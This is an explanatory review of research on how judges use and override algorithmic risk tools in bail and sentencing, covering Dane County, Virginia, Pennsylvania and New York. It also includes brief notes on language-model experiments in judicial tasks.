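The share on the left should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. So if correct signature bonds rise by one point when the judge sees the tool, unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by one point.

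In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, correct signature bonds made up 52.4% of cases without the printout and 53.1% with it. Unnecessary cash bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points, a change well within chance. Signature bonds followed by a new arrest fell from 22.4% to 21.3%, also within chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for differences between defendants, and also found no significant change in either kind of mistake. Their analysis covers only around 40% of the trial's cases, and they present it as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final result.

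They also asked how the tool would have done if it had set bail alone. No defendant in the trial had bail set this way, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. The range was narrow enough to show that the tool would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did. The judge does better if unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. At the lower ratios they tested, the data do not show which does better.

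This result is at least partly due to the county's choice of formula. A more lenient formula applied to the same scores would have recommended less unnecessary cash bail, but it would also have recommended releasing more people who went on to be arrested.

The language model Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the PSA's inputs and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Llama 3 is far behind current models, so the result is a poor guide to what language models can do now. The judge never saw its answers, so the test provides no evidence about whether a tool influences judges.

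### Evidence from laboratories and before-and-after studies

Laboratory experiments also find small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw an algorithm's advice. Participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases. Those who already agreed with the advice had no reason to change, so the rate was probably higher when the algorithm disagreed with them.

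In the second experiment, by Green and Chen (2019), participants who saw the algorithm's output predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm. They ignored advice that would have helped them, which is the opposite of automation bias. The advice also had different effects by race for high-risk defendants, so even modest influence can affect racial groups unequally.

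The participants in these experiments were lay people who made predictions without a defendant in the room or any risk that the press would blame them for a mistake. Judges have more experience and more to lose, and could plausibly follow the advice either more or less than the participants did.

Before-and-after studies of real courts seem to show much larger effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), which combined 22 observational studies and found that risk tools were associated with lower incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reduction small, but a court that had been locking up 50% of defendants would now lock up about 39%, a difference it would certainly notice.

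It is unclear whether the tools caused this. Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Other changes can make a tool's effect hard to isolate, as they did in Dane County. In the year before the trial, the county cut the median wait for a first hearing from 64.5 hours to 47.7. Around the same time, it introduced text-message reminders for court dates and stopped requiring drug tests of every released defendant. A study comparing the county before and after it adopted the PSA could have attributed the effects of these changes to the tool. The randomised trial found no significant difference in days in jail.

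### Why judges seem to follow tools at such different rates

Outside experiments, researchers can usually see only how often each judge's decisions match the tool's recommendations. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that this rate varied widely in bail cases. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges agreed with it less than 40% of the time, while 22% agreed more than 70% of the time. A judge's age, previous occupation and area helped to predict the rate, but the judges' observable characteristics left half of the variation unexplained.

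A lenient judge will match most of the tool's recommendations for release even without being influenced by it, so these rates do not show that some judges are more open to its influence. Anwar and colleagues found that the judges with high rates released more than three times as many defendants as those with low rates, as one would expect if the rates mostly measured leniency. The figures do show that these judges still differed from one another after they were given a tool.

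A high agreement rate is weak evidence that a tool influences judges if the tool nearly always recommends the same thing. New York City's tool recommended release without bail in 88% of the 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023 covered by Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment*. A judge who released everyone without bail would agree with it 88% of the time without reading any of the assessments.

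Judges can also cite a score without having been influenced by it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found, from interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, that they invoked scores selectively at bail hearings to justify punitive decisions when they faced heavy caseloads, legal demands and public scrutiny. A judge who mentions the score only when it supports what they already wanted to do appears to rely on the tool, but the tool has given them more freedom, because it makes a harsh decision easier to defend.

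### How far the modest effects can be generalised

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that predictive tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions so far. The Dane County figures support this for bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also find no sign that judges rely on the tools too much, pointing to frequent overrides and to Virginia, where the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time.

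That second conclusion is less secure. Frequent overrides show that judges do not follow a tool blindly, but they do not rule out automation bias. A judge could override a quarter of a tool's recommendations and still accept others that available information shows to be wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also treat the trial's null result as a sign that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. But that result concerns the accuracy of decisions, and a tool can change decisions without making them more accurate.

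The available research also limits their review. The good studies cover a few tools, almost all in US courts. The detailed figures from Dane County come from one year and largely from one commissioner, so they could easily miss a slow change like the one that followed *Booker*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call for longer studies and say the existing evidence cannot show whether more advanced technology would have a different effect.

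### Advice from language models

Language models might influence judges more than risk scores do because their output can include reasons. A judge who dismisses a "5 out of 6" as a crude average may find it harder to dismiss three paragraphs about the defendant's own history. Testing this would require a randomized trial like Dane County's.

Some experiments instead put the model in the judge's place. *Judge AI* (2026) gave GPT-4o, now an old model, cases that human judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The judges had been more likely than law students to side with a sympathetic defendant and had paid less attention to precedent, whereas the model followed precedent much as the students did. Other leading models gave similar results. A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), repeated a different experiment in which sympathy had not swayed the judges, and found that it did not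 sway the model either. These results suggest which way a model's advice might push a judge, but no judge in these experiments received advice from a model.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested an AI assistant that advises people reviewing default judgments, which are rulings against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. US courts review millions of these each year. The researchers designed the assistant with judges and court lawyers. It checks each case against a list of legal requirements and gives recommendations with citations to the documents. On requirements that involved searching many documents, it reduced users' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%.

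These effects are much larger than any in the bail research, but the task is also very different. A reviewer gives up very little discretion by following good advice on whether a required document is in the file, because that question has a correct answer, unlike the question of whether to require $300 from someone with three pending cases.

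## Departing from a tool at sentencing: Virginia and Pennsylvania

The most detailed evidence on how judges respond to a risk score at sentencing comes from Virginia, where the score results in a ticked box on a form that judges already use. Pennsylvania later introduced a sentencing tool that gives judges even less information. Both tools are advisory. Virginia's judges responded to theirs, but in ways its designers had not intended, and apparently less over time. Most of the Pennsylvania judges who agreed to an interview had never looked at theirs.

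### How Virginia's tool entered the guidelines

Virginia has had voluntary sentencing guidelines since the 1980s, and its judges must give written reasons for a sentence outside the recommended range. In 1994 the state abolished parole, required prisoners to serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, legislators also asked the new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission to "examine the feasibility" of moving 25% of nonviolent felony offenders into alternative programmes, according to *Risk Assessment*, a guide to the scheme. The commission took this to mean 25% of those who would otherwise have gone to jail or prison.

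Stevenson and Doleac describe how the commission built the tool. Its researchers studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to see which facts predicted a new felony conviction within three years. The score adds points for the type of offence, criminal record, age, gender, employment and marital status. Age counts heavily, with 13 points for being under 30 and only nine for five or more previous adult incarcerations. The commission then set the cut-off so that the lowest-scoring 25% fell below it, a policy choice like Kentucky's cut-off of 14. After a pilot in six judicial circuits, the tool went statewide in July 2002.

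It covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies who have no violent convictions and whose guideline range calls for jail or prison. A prosecutor or probation officer fills in the worksheet. If the score is below the cut-off, they tick a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet, just under the guideline range. The alternative can be probation or a shorter term in jail for a defendant facing prison, and is a sentence without custody for one facing jail. Judges can find the score itself behind the cover sheet, but it only ranks defendants against each other and doesn't give a probability of reoffending.

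The tick adds diversion to the sentences that count as following the guidelines, but it leaves the original range in place. A judge can therefore give a low-risk defendant either probation or the usual prison term without writing reasons. Legally, the tool gave judges more discretion than they had before, so if it narrowed their decisions, it did so through how they reacted to it.

### The comparison at the cut-off

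Stevenson and Doleac wrote up their evaluation in 2019 and published a revised version in 2024. They first compared defendants just below the cut-off, who got the tick, with those just above it, who did not. The two groups were similar in age, race, criminal record and recommended sentence, and they found no sign that staff had adjusted scores to move people across the cut-off.

In the 2019 version, defendants just inside the diversion range were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just outside it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac (2023) give almost the same percentage for sentence length in the *Online Appendix* to the published version. They also give the difference as 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months. The margin of error is wide, from about five days to a little over three months.

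Virginia's six-point effect is close to the effect of the printout in Dane County's bail hearings, but the Dane County figure is an average over everyone in the experiment, while Virginia's covers only defendants near the cut-off.

Judges diverted 44% of the defendants the tool recommended for diversion and 16% of the others. The tool's influence does not explain all of that 28-point gap, because defendants with low scores tend to have shorter records, and judges would have diverted more of them anyway. Judges often went against the tool, and 56% of the defendants it recommended did not get the lighter punishment.

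Some of the tool's influence probably came through prosecutors. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the lawyers can see the worksheet while they negotiate. A prosecutor who noticed the tick may have offered a better deal, which the judge then approved. About 30% of the defendants who appeared eligible had no score. The rules excluded some of them, but the available records did not show this. In other cases staff skipped the worksheet, apparently more often when a plea deal had already fixed the sentence.

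### The comparison with ineligible defendants

The jump at the cut-off cannot show whether the tool changed sentencing overall. Stevenson and Doleac therefore compared eligible defendants before and after July 2002, and used defendants who were never eligible to allow for other changes in the courts:

Effect = (eligible after − eligible before) − (ineligible after − ineligible before)

If judges were becoming harsher towards everyone in those years, the change would appear in both brackets and cancel out. The method fails if sentences in the two brackets were already diverging for some other reason, but they had followed similar trends before courts adopted the tool.

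Virginia adopted the tool to reduce incarceration, but the tool did not reduce it. In the published appendix, which covers about 65,000 defendants, the incarceration rate of eligible defendants rose by between 0.4 and 1 percentage point relative to the others, and their sentences became 2% to 4% longer. None of these changes was statistically significant. In the appendix's simulations, incarceration would have fallen substantially if judges had followed every recommendation instead of using their discretion. It would have fallen by 19 percentage points if every low-risk defendant had avoided custody, or by 7 points if those facing prison had spent 12 months in jail instead.

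Stevenson and Doleac infer that judges also reacted to the absence of a tick, which would explain why sentences did not fall overall even though some defendants got shorter ones and the tool could only recommend leniency. In the 2019 version, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have treated an empty box as a warning, although nothing on the form advised them to be harsher with the higher-risk group.

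So judges moved towards the tool's ranking of defendants, even though they ignored much of its advice. The appendix suggests that the link between predicted risk and sentence length became roughly a quarter stronger after 2002. This change would not have been visible from the overall incarceration rate alone, just as two changes in Dane County cancelled out in the overall bail rate.

In 2001, Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders that can only make the guidelines harsher, by raising the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300% for people with higher scores. Defendants just above the first cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were about 34% longer. Yet the average sentence for rape fell by about 24% after the tool arrived. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex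 Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing*, report that sentences for sexual assault rose while those for rape fell. One possible explanation for the fall is that judges could use a low score to defend a lighter sentence against political criticism. Sex offences made up only about 3% of the felony cases, so these estimates are less certain than those for the nonviolent tool.

### No detectable effect on reoffending

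If judges had been giving less prison time to safer people and more to dangerous ones, crime should have fallen. The 2019 version instead found that the share of eligible defendants with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point. The appendix reports a rise of 0.8 points, which is not statistically significant. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that the tool did not detectably improve public safety.

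One reason is that the tool does not predict reconviction very well. Given one randomly chosen offender who was convicted again and one who was not, the tool gives the first a higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine learning model with many more facts about each defendant, including race, and it reached only 59%, so the worksheet's crudeness is not the main problem. People convicted of minor nonviolent felonies are fairly similar, which makes it hard to predict which of them will be convicted again.

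They also considered whether prison was making high-risk people more likely to offend, but found no evidence of it. Defendants just above the cut-off, who were locked up more often, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. Their preferred explanation is that judges had other aims, which conflicted with the tool most clearly when the defendant was young.

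### Leniency towards young defendants

Young people reoffend more, so nearly every risk tool gives them higher scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. When a Virginia judge sentenced a 20-year-old, the risk assessment form therefore conflicted with a long legal tradition.

Stevenson and Doleac compared what happened to young defendants with what would have happened if judges had followed the tool completely. Each figure in the table is the change for younger defendants relative to older ones.

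| Group and source | Measure | What happened | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 23, 2019 version | Chance of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Under 23, published appendix | Chance of incarceration | +4 to +5 points | +8 to +16 points |
| Under 30, published appendix | Chance of incarceration | +3.5 points | +9.4 points |
| Under 30, published appendix | Sentence length | +11% | +33% |

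The ranges for full compliance depend mainly on the sentence a low-risk defendant gets when the judge follows the tool. In every version, the tool made sentencing harsher for young defendants, but judges prevented most of the increase that full compliance would have caused.

Judges followed the tool only partly for all defendants, which would have shrunk its full effect on any group, so the gap between 4 points and 15 does not prove that they were protecting the young in particular. A better test compares defendants with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge. In the appendix, those under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants. In the 2019 version, they were also 6 to 7 points more likely to be diverted, whether or not the tool recommended it.

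Even this comparison has a weakness, because youth adds so many points that a young defendant usually has fewer points from other factors, such as criminal record, than an older one with the same score. A judge who ignored the score and considered only the record would therefore seem lenient to the young. The recommended sentence also depends on the record, so it partly corrects for this, but probably not completely.

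Among the judges who responded most to the tick, sentences for young defendants rose by about as much as they did across the whole bench, and by far less than full compliance would have required. These judges used the tool but seem to have disregarded it when it counted youth against a defendant.

### Race and differences between courts

The tool does not use race, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to fall below the cut-off than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Differences in previous incarceration and employment explained much of this gap. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in the racial difference in sentencing, even though the gap might be expected to widen it. The 2019 version could not rule out a moderate effect, a rise of up to 12% in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'.

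Judges' discretion helped young defendants but disadvantaged Black defendants. According to the appendix, Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. Unemployed defendants received sentences about 7% shorter, and women about 12% shorter.

Stevenson and Doleac found a clearer pattern among the half of judges whose decisions changed most at the cut-off. Among these judges, the chance of incarceration for Black defendants rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants after the tool arrived, and their sentences became about 17% longer. The increase in incarceration is only borderline significant. Each judge had few cases near the cut-off, so the group probably includes some judges by chance. Stevenson and Doleac call the finding a red flag and are reluctant to generalise from it.

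A tool that only some judges follow can also make sentencing less consistent from judge to judge, as in the invented example of judges A and B. The Virginia figures show that judges responded to the tool very differently, so this could have happened there, but the figures do not show whether it did.

### What Virginia's judges think of the tool

The judges' own accounts vary just as much. Stevenson and Doleac cite a statewide survey by John Monahan, Brandon Garrett and colleagues, in which only half the judges said they always or almost always considered the tool's result. Another 38% said they relied mainly on judicial experience. One judge, speaking to Garrett and Monahan, compared using the tool to going to psychics.

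Others may not have known enough about the tool to reject it. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) reports that 29% of Virginia judges surveyed were "very familiar" with it, while 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar. The tool had gone statewide some 15 years earlier. A judge who does not know that youth adds 13 points to the score might count a defendant's age twice, once through the score and once directly, or might hold youth against a defendant they would normally have treated more gently.

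A strong majority of the judges accepted that the risk of reoffending should matter at sentencing, so hostility to prediction doesn't explain most of the departures from the tool. But most also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. Stevenson and Doleac cite related research by Garrett and colleagues, which found that judges diverted more low-risk defendants in counties that offered options such as mental health treatment. Some of the departures therefore involved hardly any discretion, because the judge had no programme to send the defendant to.

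The tool's influence appears to have faded quickly. In the 2019 version, the jump in sentence length at the cut-off was largest in the first two years and had shrunk by fiscal years 2004–05. In most later periods, it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who were diverted also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. This decline is less certain because another count gives 42% for 2016.

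Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges noticed the tool at first because of training and novelty, or that they tried it and found it unhelpful. Judges may instead have learned which facts produce a high score and begun to weigh those facts themselves, as Dane County's commissioner thought he had. Their sentences would then rise gradually with risk, with no jump at the cut-off, and the tool would seem to have lost its influence even though judges had absorbed it. The falling diversion rate makes this less likely, but the cut-off method alone cannot rule it out.

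### A second evaluation of the Virginia tool

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes another study of Virginia, led by the management researcher Yi-Jen Ho, with more favourable results. The "AI" in the title is Virginia's points worksheet. In more than 50,000 convictions, a recommendation for alternative punishment made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. It also shortened their jail terms by nearly a month on average.

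These results fit the jump that Stevenson and Doleac found at the cut-off. They are also consistent with the finding of no overall reduction, because they concern defendants who were recommended for an alternative, and judges offset the leniency toward that group by sentencing other defendants more harshly. Ho also found that judges were less willing to follow the recommendation for Black defendants, who were denied alternatives 6% more often than similar white defendants and served about a month longer. That agrees with the finding that judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

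Ho's claim that following the tool reduces reoffending is weaker. About 14% of low-risk offenders reoffended when the judge followed the recommendation, compared with nearly 26% when the judge locked them up instead. But the gap could just as easily exist because judges noticed something the worksheet left out, and rejected the recommendation for people who seemed more dangerous and would have reoffended more often anyway.

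### How Pennsylvania's score became a box

According to *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a risk tool for sentencing in 2010, and it was introduced a decade later. The tool gives a score from 0 to 18 by adding up points for age, gender, previous convictions, the current offence and juvenile record. Someone under 21 gets five points for age, and someone over 49 gets none. The score places the defendant's risk of a new conviction within three years of release in a low, typical or high category.

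An early design would have shown judges the score and a chart comparing the defendant with other people. Between 2017 and 2019, the state's sentencing commission received more than 100 statements about the tool from civil liberties groups, academics, community organisations and others, most of them hostile. Many argued that it would reproduce racial bias. Probation officers complained that it would add to their work. The commission had to produce something by law, so it removed the most controversial parts one by one and asked for comments each time.

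By the launch in July 2020, judges saw only a small text box on the guidelines form. It reads "Additional Information" if the defendant is in the low or the high category, and "NA" if they are in the middle. The first message is a recommendation to find out more about the defendant before sentencing, typically by ordering a pre-sentence report from the probation department. The commission hoped these reports would help judges identify people who could safely receive an alternative to prison.

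This does not fit any of Albright's four ways of presenting a tool to a judge. It is a recommendation without a prediction, and it concerns paperwork instead of the sentence. The safest and the most dangerous defendants get the same two words. A judge could probably guess which kind a defendant was, but only by using the judgment that the tool was supposed to assist.

### Why Pennsylvania's judges ignored it

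Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges from five counties, including Philadelphia and Allegheny, which contains Pittsburgh, as well as three probation officers and four current or former commission staff. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it ever affecting whether they ordered a report.

The box can change a sentence only if the judge notices it, orders a report they would not otherwise have ordered, learns something from that report, and sentences differently as a result. The interviews suggest problems at every step.

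All but two of the judges Pruss interviewed held at least one mistaken belief about the tool, such as that it displayed a risk score. Several asked Pruss to show them where the box was. One said they had never known whether the information would come by email or as "a winter weather alert". Another did not believe the county had such a tool and phoned their supervising judge during the interview. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. Ordinary judicial training may not have helped much either, as one judge had an online session running in the background during the interview.

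Judges who knew about the box had little reason to act on it. Some already ordered a report after every trial, others almost never ordered one, and none wanted to change their habits. A report can take 60 days or more, which the defendant may spend in jail. One judge refused to add eight weeks "because some computer program said so". Nearly half the judges did not find the reports useful, since in many counties they contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. Judges said even the more detailed reports rarely changed a sentence.

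Many judges also objected to risk tools on principle. About half worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, and one said at the start of the interview that they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But Pruss argues that distrust was a secondary reason. A small majority supported using risk tools somewhere in the criminal justice system, and most reported following the sentencing guidelines. Four judges were outspoken supporters of other risk tools, but only one of them regularly consulted this one.

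That argument is persuasive for these judges. If they had ignored the tool mainly because they disliked algorithms, those most inclined to support it would probably have used it.

### How much the interviews can show

Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15 (17%), some of whom were found through other participants. The sample is too small and self-selected to show what share of Pennsylvania's judges use the tool. Pruss reasons that judges who agree to discuss a risk tool probably know more about it than their colleagues, so actual use may be even lower than the interviews suggest. This is plausible, particularly since some judges declined to take part because they had never heard of the tool.

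The judges' explanations are harder to check. People who take pride in their independence have a reason to play down anything that might influence them. Nine of the 15 said that judges don't like being told what to do, but did not include themselves. Pruss, who is open about having campaigned against this kind of technology, developed the interview questions with paid advisers from a group that opposes life imprisonment without parole. Both facts could have affected the questions and the judges' answers.

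The commission's own initial analysis, in 2021, supports the main finding alongside the interviews. It found no change in how often judges ordered reports. The data came from the scheme's first months, while the pandemic was disrupting the courts, so the analysis could have missed a slow increase. Still, its result is hard to reconcile with judges paying close attention to the box.

Pruss goes further and argues that states should abandon risk tools because they cost a lot and achieve little. Pennsylvania is an odd case to base that argument on, because opponents had spent years removing the features most likely to influence a judge. At least one campaigner welcomed the weakened version as far less harmful. Its failure is weak evidence of what would have happened if judges had seen the original score and chart.

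These judges may still have another tool available. In some of the counties, the pre-sentence report includes a different and much more detailed risk assessment. In one county, the probation officer who writes the report also recommends a specific sentence. A judge who has never noticed the state's box may still pay attention to that recommendation. If so, some of the judge's discretion has passed to the probation officer, much as the binding federal guidelines gave prosecutors more power.

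### Why judges follow some advice and not other advice

Judges' freedom to ignore these tools cannot be the only reason they do so. Virginia's sentencing guidelines are also voluntary, and the recommended range appears on the same cover sheet as the diversion box, yet about 80% of sentences have complied with the guidelines since 2000. Judges would have chosen some of those sentences anyway, but the rate is still far above the 44% of diversion recommendations that they followed.

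Virginia judges face consequences for rejecting the guideline range but not for rejecting the diversion recommendation. They must give written reasons for a sentence outside the range, and since 2009 the legislature has formally considered compliance when deciding whether to reappoint a judge. A judge who ignores the diversion box and imposes the usual prison term has still complied with the guidelines. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that a risk tool can carry out a reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from its recommendations. Virginia could have required reasons for jailing anyone the tool recommended for diversion. It did not, so its modest results are a poor guide to how judges would behave in a court that required such reasons.

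## Whether judges' departures improve on the tool

Whether a court loses anything by discouraging overrides, as Virginia could have done, depends partly on how good the overrides are.

The case for letting judges override a tool is that they know things it leaves out. A judge may learn that a defendant missed court because they were in hospital, or has just started drug treatment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention expressions of remorse and gang tattoos as other facts available to a judge but not to a tool. The case against is that judges also react to things that have little to do with risk, such as a defendant's manner or their own tiredness, whereas a formula gives the same facts the same score every time. Both arguments are surely partly right, and the best attempts to find out which matters more come from research on bail decisions.

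### What nobody observes about jailed defendants

When a judge releases a defendant against a tool's advice, the court can later check whether that person returned to court. It cannot run the same check on a decision to jail someone against the tool's advice, because a defendant in jail has no chance to miss court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 defendants, but Judge A releases 60 and jails 40. Of the 60 released, 12 (20%) miss court. If the other 40 would have missed court at the same rate, 8 of them would have done so, and A jailed people who were no riskier than the ones they released. If A noticed real warning signs, 30 of the 40 might have missed court. A's own cases are consistent with any number from 0 to 40. It would be wrong to assume that the jailed defendants were like released ones with the same score, because that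 assumes A noticed nothing useful, which is the point in dispute.

Random assignment helps. Suppose the court also sends 100 similar defendants to Judge B, who is more lenient.

| | Released | Missed court | Jailed | Would miss court if all 100 were released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60 | 12 | 40 | 12 to 52 |
| Judge B | 90 | 21 | 10 | 21 to 31 |

The two groups differ only by chance, so B's narrower range applies to A's defendants too. Between 9 and 19 of the 40 people A jailed, or roughly 23% to 48%, would therefore have missed court if released. A could tell riskier defendants from safer ones to some degree, but most of those A jailed would have come to court.

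With data on many judges, researchers can plot each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court, fit a line, and extend it to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. In this example, the line reaches a missed-court rate of about 24% at that point. This is still a guess about the people whom even lenient judges jail, but the line extends less far beyond the data if some judges release nearly everyone.

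### The New York simulations

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, made this comparison famous. It used differences in leniency among New York City's bail judges and, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, simulated what would have happened if a machine learning algorithm had made the release decisions. The algorithm could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

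The judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people who faced minor charges and treating lower-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges did, which suggests that the unpredictable part of their decisions made the results worse.

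These gains come from replacing judges with a binding rule, so they do not show what happens when judges see a tool's advice and override it. They also depend on the judges having shared the algorithm's aim. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the gains remained if judges also cared about a defendant's job or marriage, but judges could have had other aims.

### When a different decision is a mistake

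A judge who releases a risky defendant may have misjudged the risk, or may have understood it and decided it didn't justify jail. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves that court data cannot separate these explanations without further assumptions. If every recorded fact about a defendant might affect how much a judge minds jailing them, any pattern of decisions will fit some set of aims. According to Rambachan, the 2018 comparison implicitly assumed that all the judges had the same aims, applied them equally to every defendant and had equally good private information.

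Rambachan's own test assumes less, because it allows each judge to have different aims, which can depend on a few chosen facts, such as the defendant's race and age. It assumes that other recorded facts, such as past missed court dates, affect only the judge's estimate of risk. Among defendants of the same race and age group, the judge should therefore jail the riskiest first.

Suppose a judge releases young white defendants with long records, and 40% of them miss court. The same judge jails some young white defendants with clean records. Based on more lenient judges' cases, at most 25% of those jailed would have missed court. No level of strictness towards young white defendants can explain both choices, so the judge must have misjudged the risk.

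In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied the test to the city's 25 busiest bail judges, who heard 243,118 of the cases from 2008 to 2013. They found that at least 20% of these judges made systematic mistakes about who would miss court if judges' aims could depend on the defendant's race and age, and at least 32% did if aims could depend on race and whether the charge was a felony. Both figures are minimums because the test detects only mistakes that none of the permitted aims could explain.

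The result depends on what judges were trying to prevent. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted a missed court date or any new arrest as a single bad outcome, at least 64% of the judges failed the test. When they let judges weigh missed court dates, nonviolent crime and violent crime differently, the minimum fell back to 20%.

Aims that the records do not capture are harder to account for. A judge may be reluctant to jail a single parent, who may also be more likely to miss court because nobody else can look after the children. If the judge releases the parent knowing the risk, the decision could look like a mistake. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that family circumstances could distort their results in this way. New York also changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so the figures may not describe its judges today.

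The test also suggests where narrowing discretion would do the least harm. The clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, whom judges treated too much alike. Rambachan calculates that using an algorithm only for those defendants would have done at least as well as the judges who made mistakes, and up to 20% better, on a cautious measure that weighs missed court dates against detention. Using it for all of those judges' cases could have done up to 25% worse, depending on the weight given to detention.

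### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw a tool's recommendations and often rejected them. Their data cover 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic US city. The tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for defendants who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

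The judges paid attention to the tool. Their release rate dropped by almost 14 percentage points at the cut-off where its recommendation changed from release to detention, more than twice the jump in incarceration that Stevenson and Doleac found in Virginia. The score on the judge's report also changed from 5 to 6 at that point, so the recommendation may not explain the whole drop. The judges still overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

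Some of these judges may simply have wanted to release more or fewer people than the tool's designers did. That is a difference in policy, not a mistake about risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores:

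Effect of discretion = misconduct rate under the judge − misconduct rate under the tool at the same release rate

Misconduct means a missed court date or a new arrest, and the rate covers only released defendants. A positive result means the judge released riskier people than the tool would have. The researchers estimated the second term by extending a line across judges, as in the example of A and B. The court assigned judges to shifts in a way that matched them with defendants almost at random.

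By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. On average, their discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 points, to about 16%. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% in the later journal version.

They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

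The result also depends on a surprising estimate that the misconduct rate would have been lower if every defendant had been free before trial. Among the 83% who were free, 15.9% committed misconduct, but the researchers estimate that only 14.7% would have done so if everyone had been free. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, so the judges would have been jailing the safer people. But the 14.7% has a margin of error of about two points either way, and at the top of that range the jailed defendants would have been riskier than the others. Releasing everyone would also have raised the number of defendants who committed misconduct from about 13 to 15 in every 100, even if the rate among those released fell.

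Money bail may explain some of the judges' poor results. A judge who set bail did not fully control who stayed in jail, because a risky defendant with savings could leave while a safer one who could not pay remained. The study counts defendants who could not pay as detained. The weaker judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than the others and did particularly badly when they used it.

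The city's procedure also gave judges little chance to use the information that is supposed to justify overrides. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant no questions, and prosecutors almost never attended. Judges who learn more about defendants might do better, but they would also have more irrelevant details to react to.

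This does not contradict the Dane County result, where the tool alone did worse than the commissioner on unnecessary cash bail, because Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which removed differences in harshness.

### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as weaker judges did, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. The two groups also had similar politics and years of experience. The one clear difference was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

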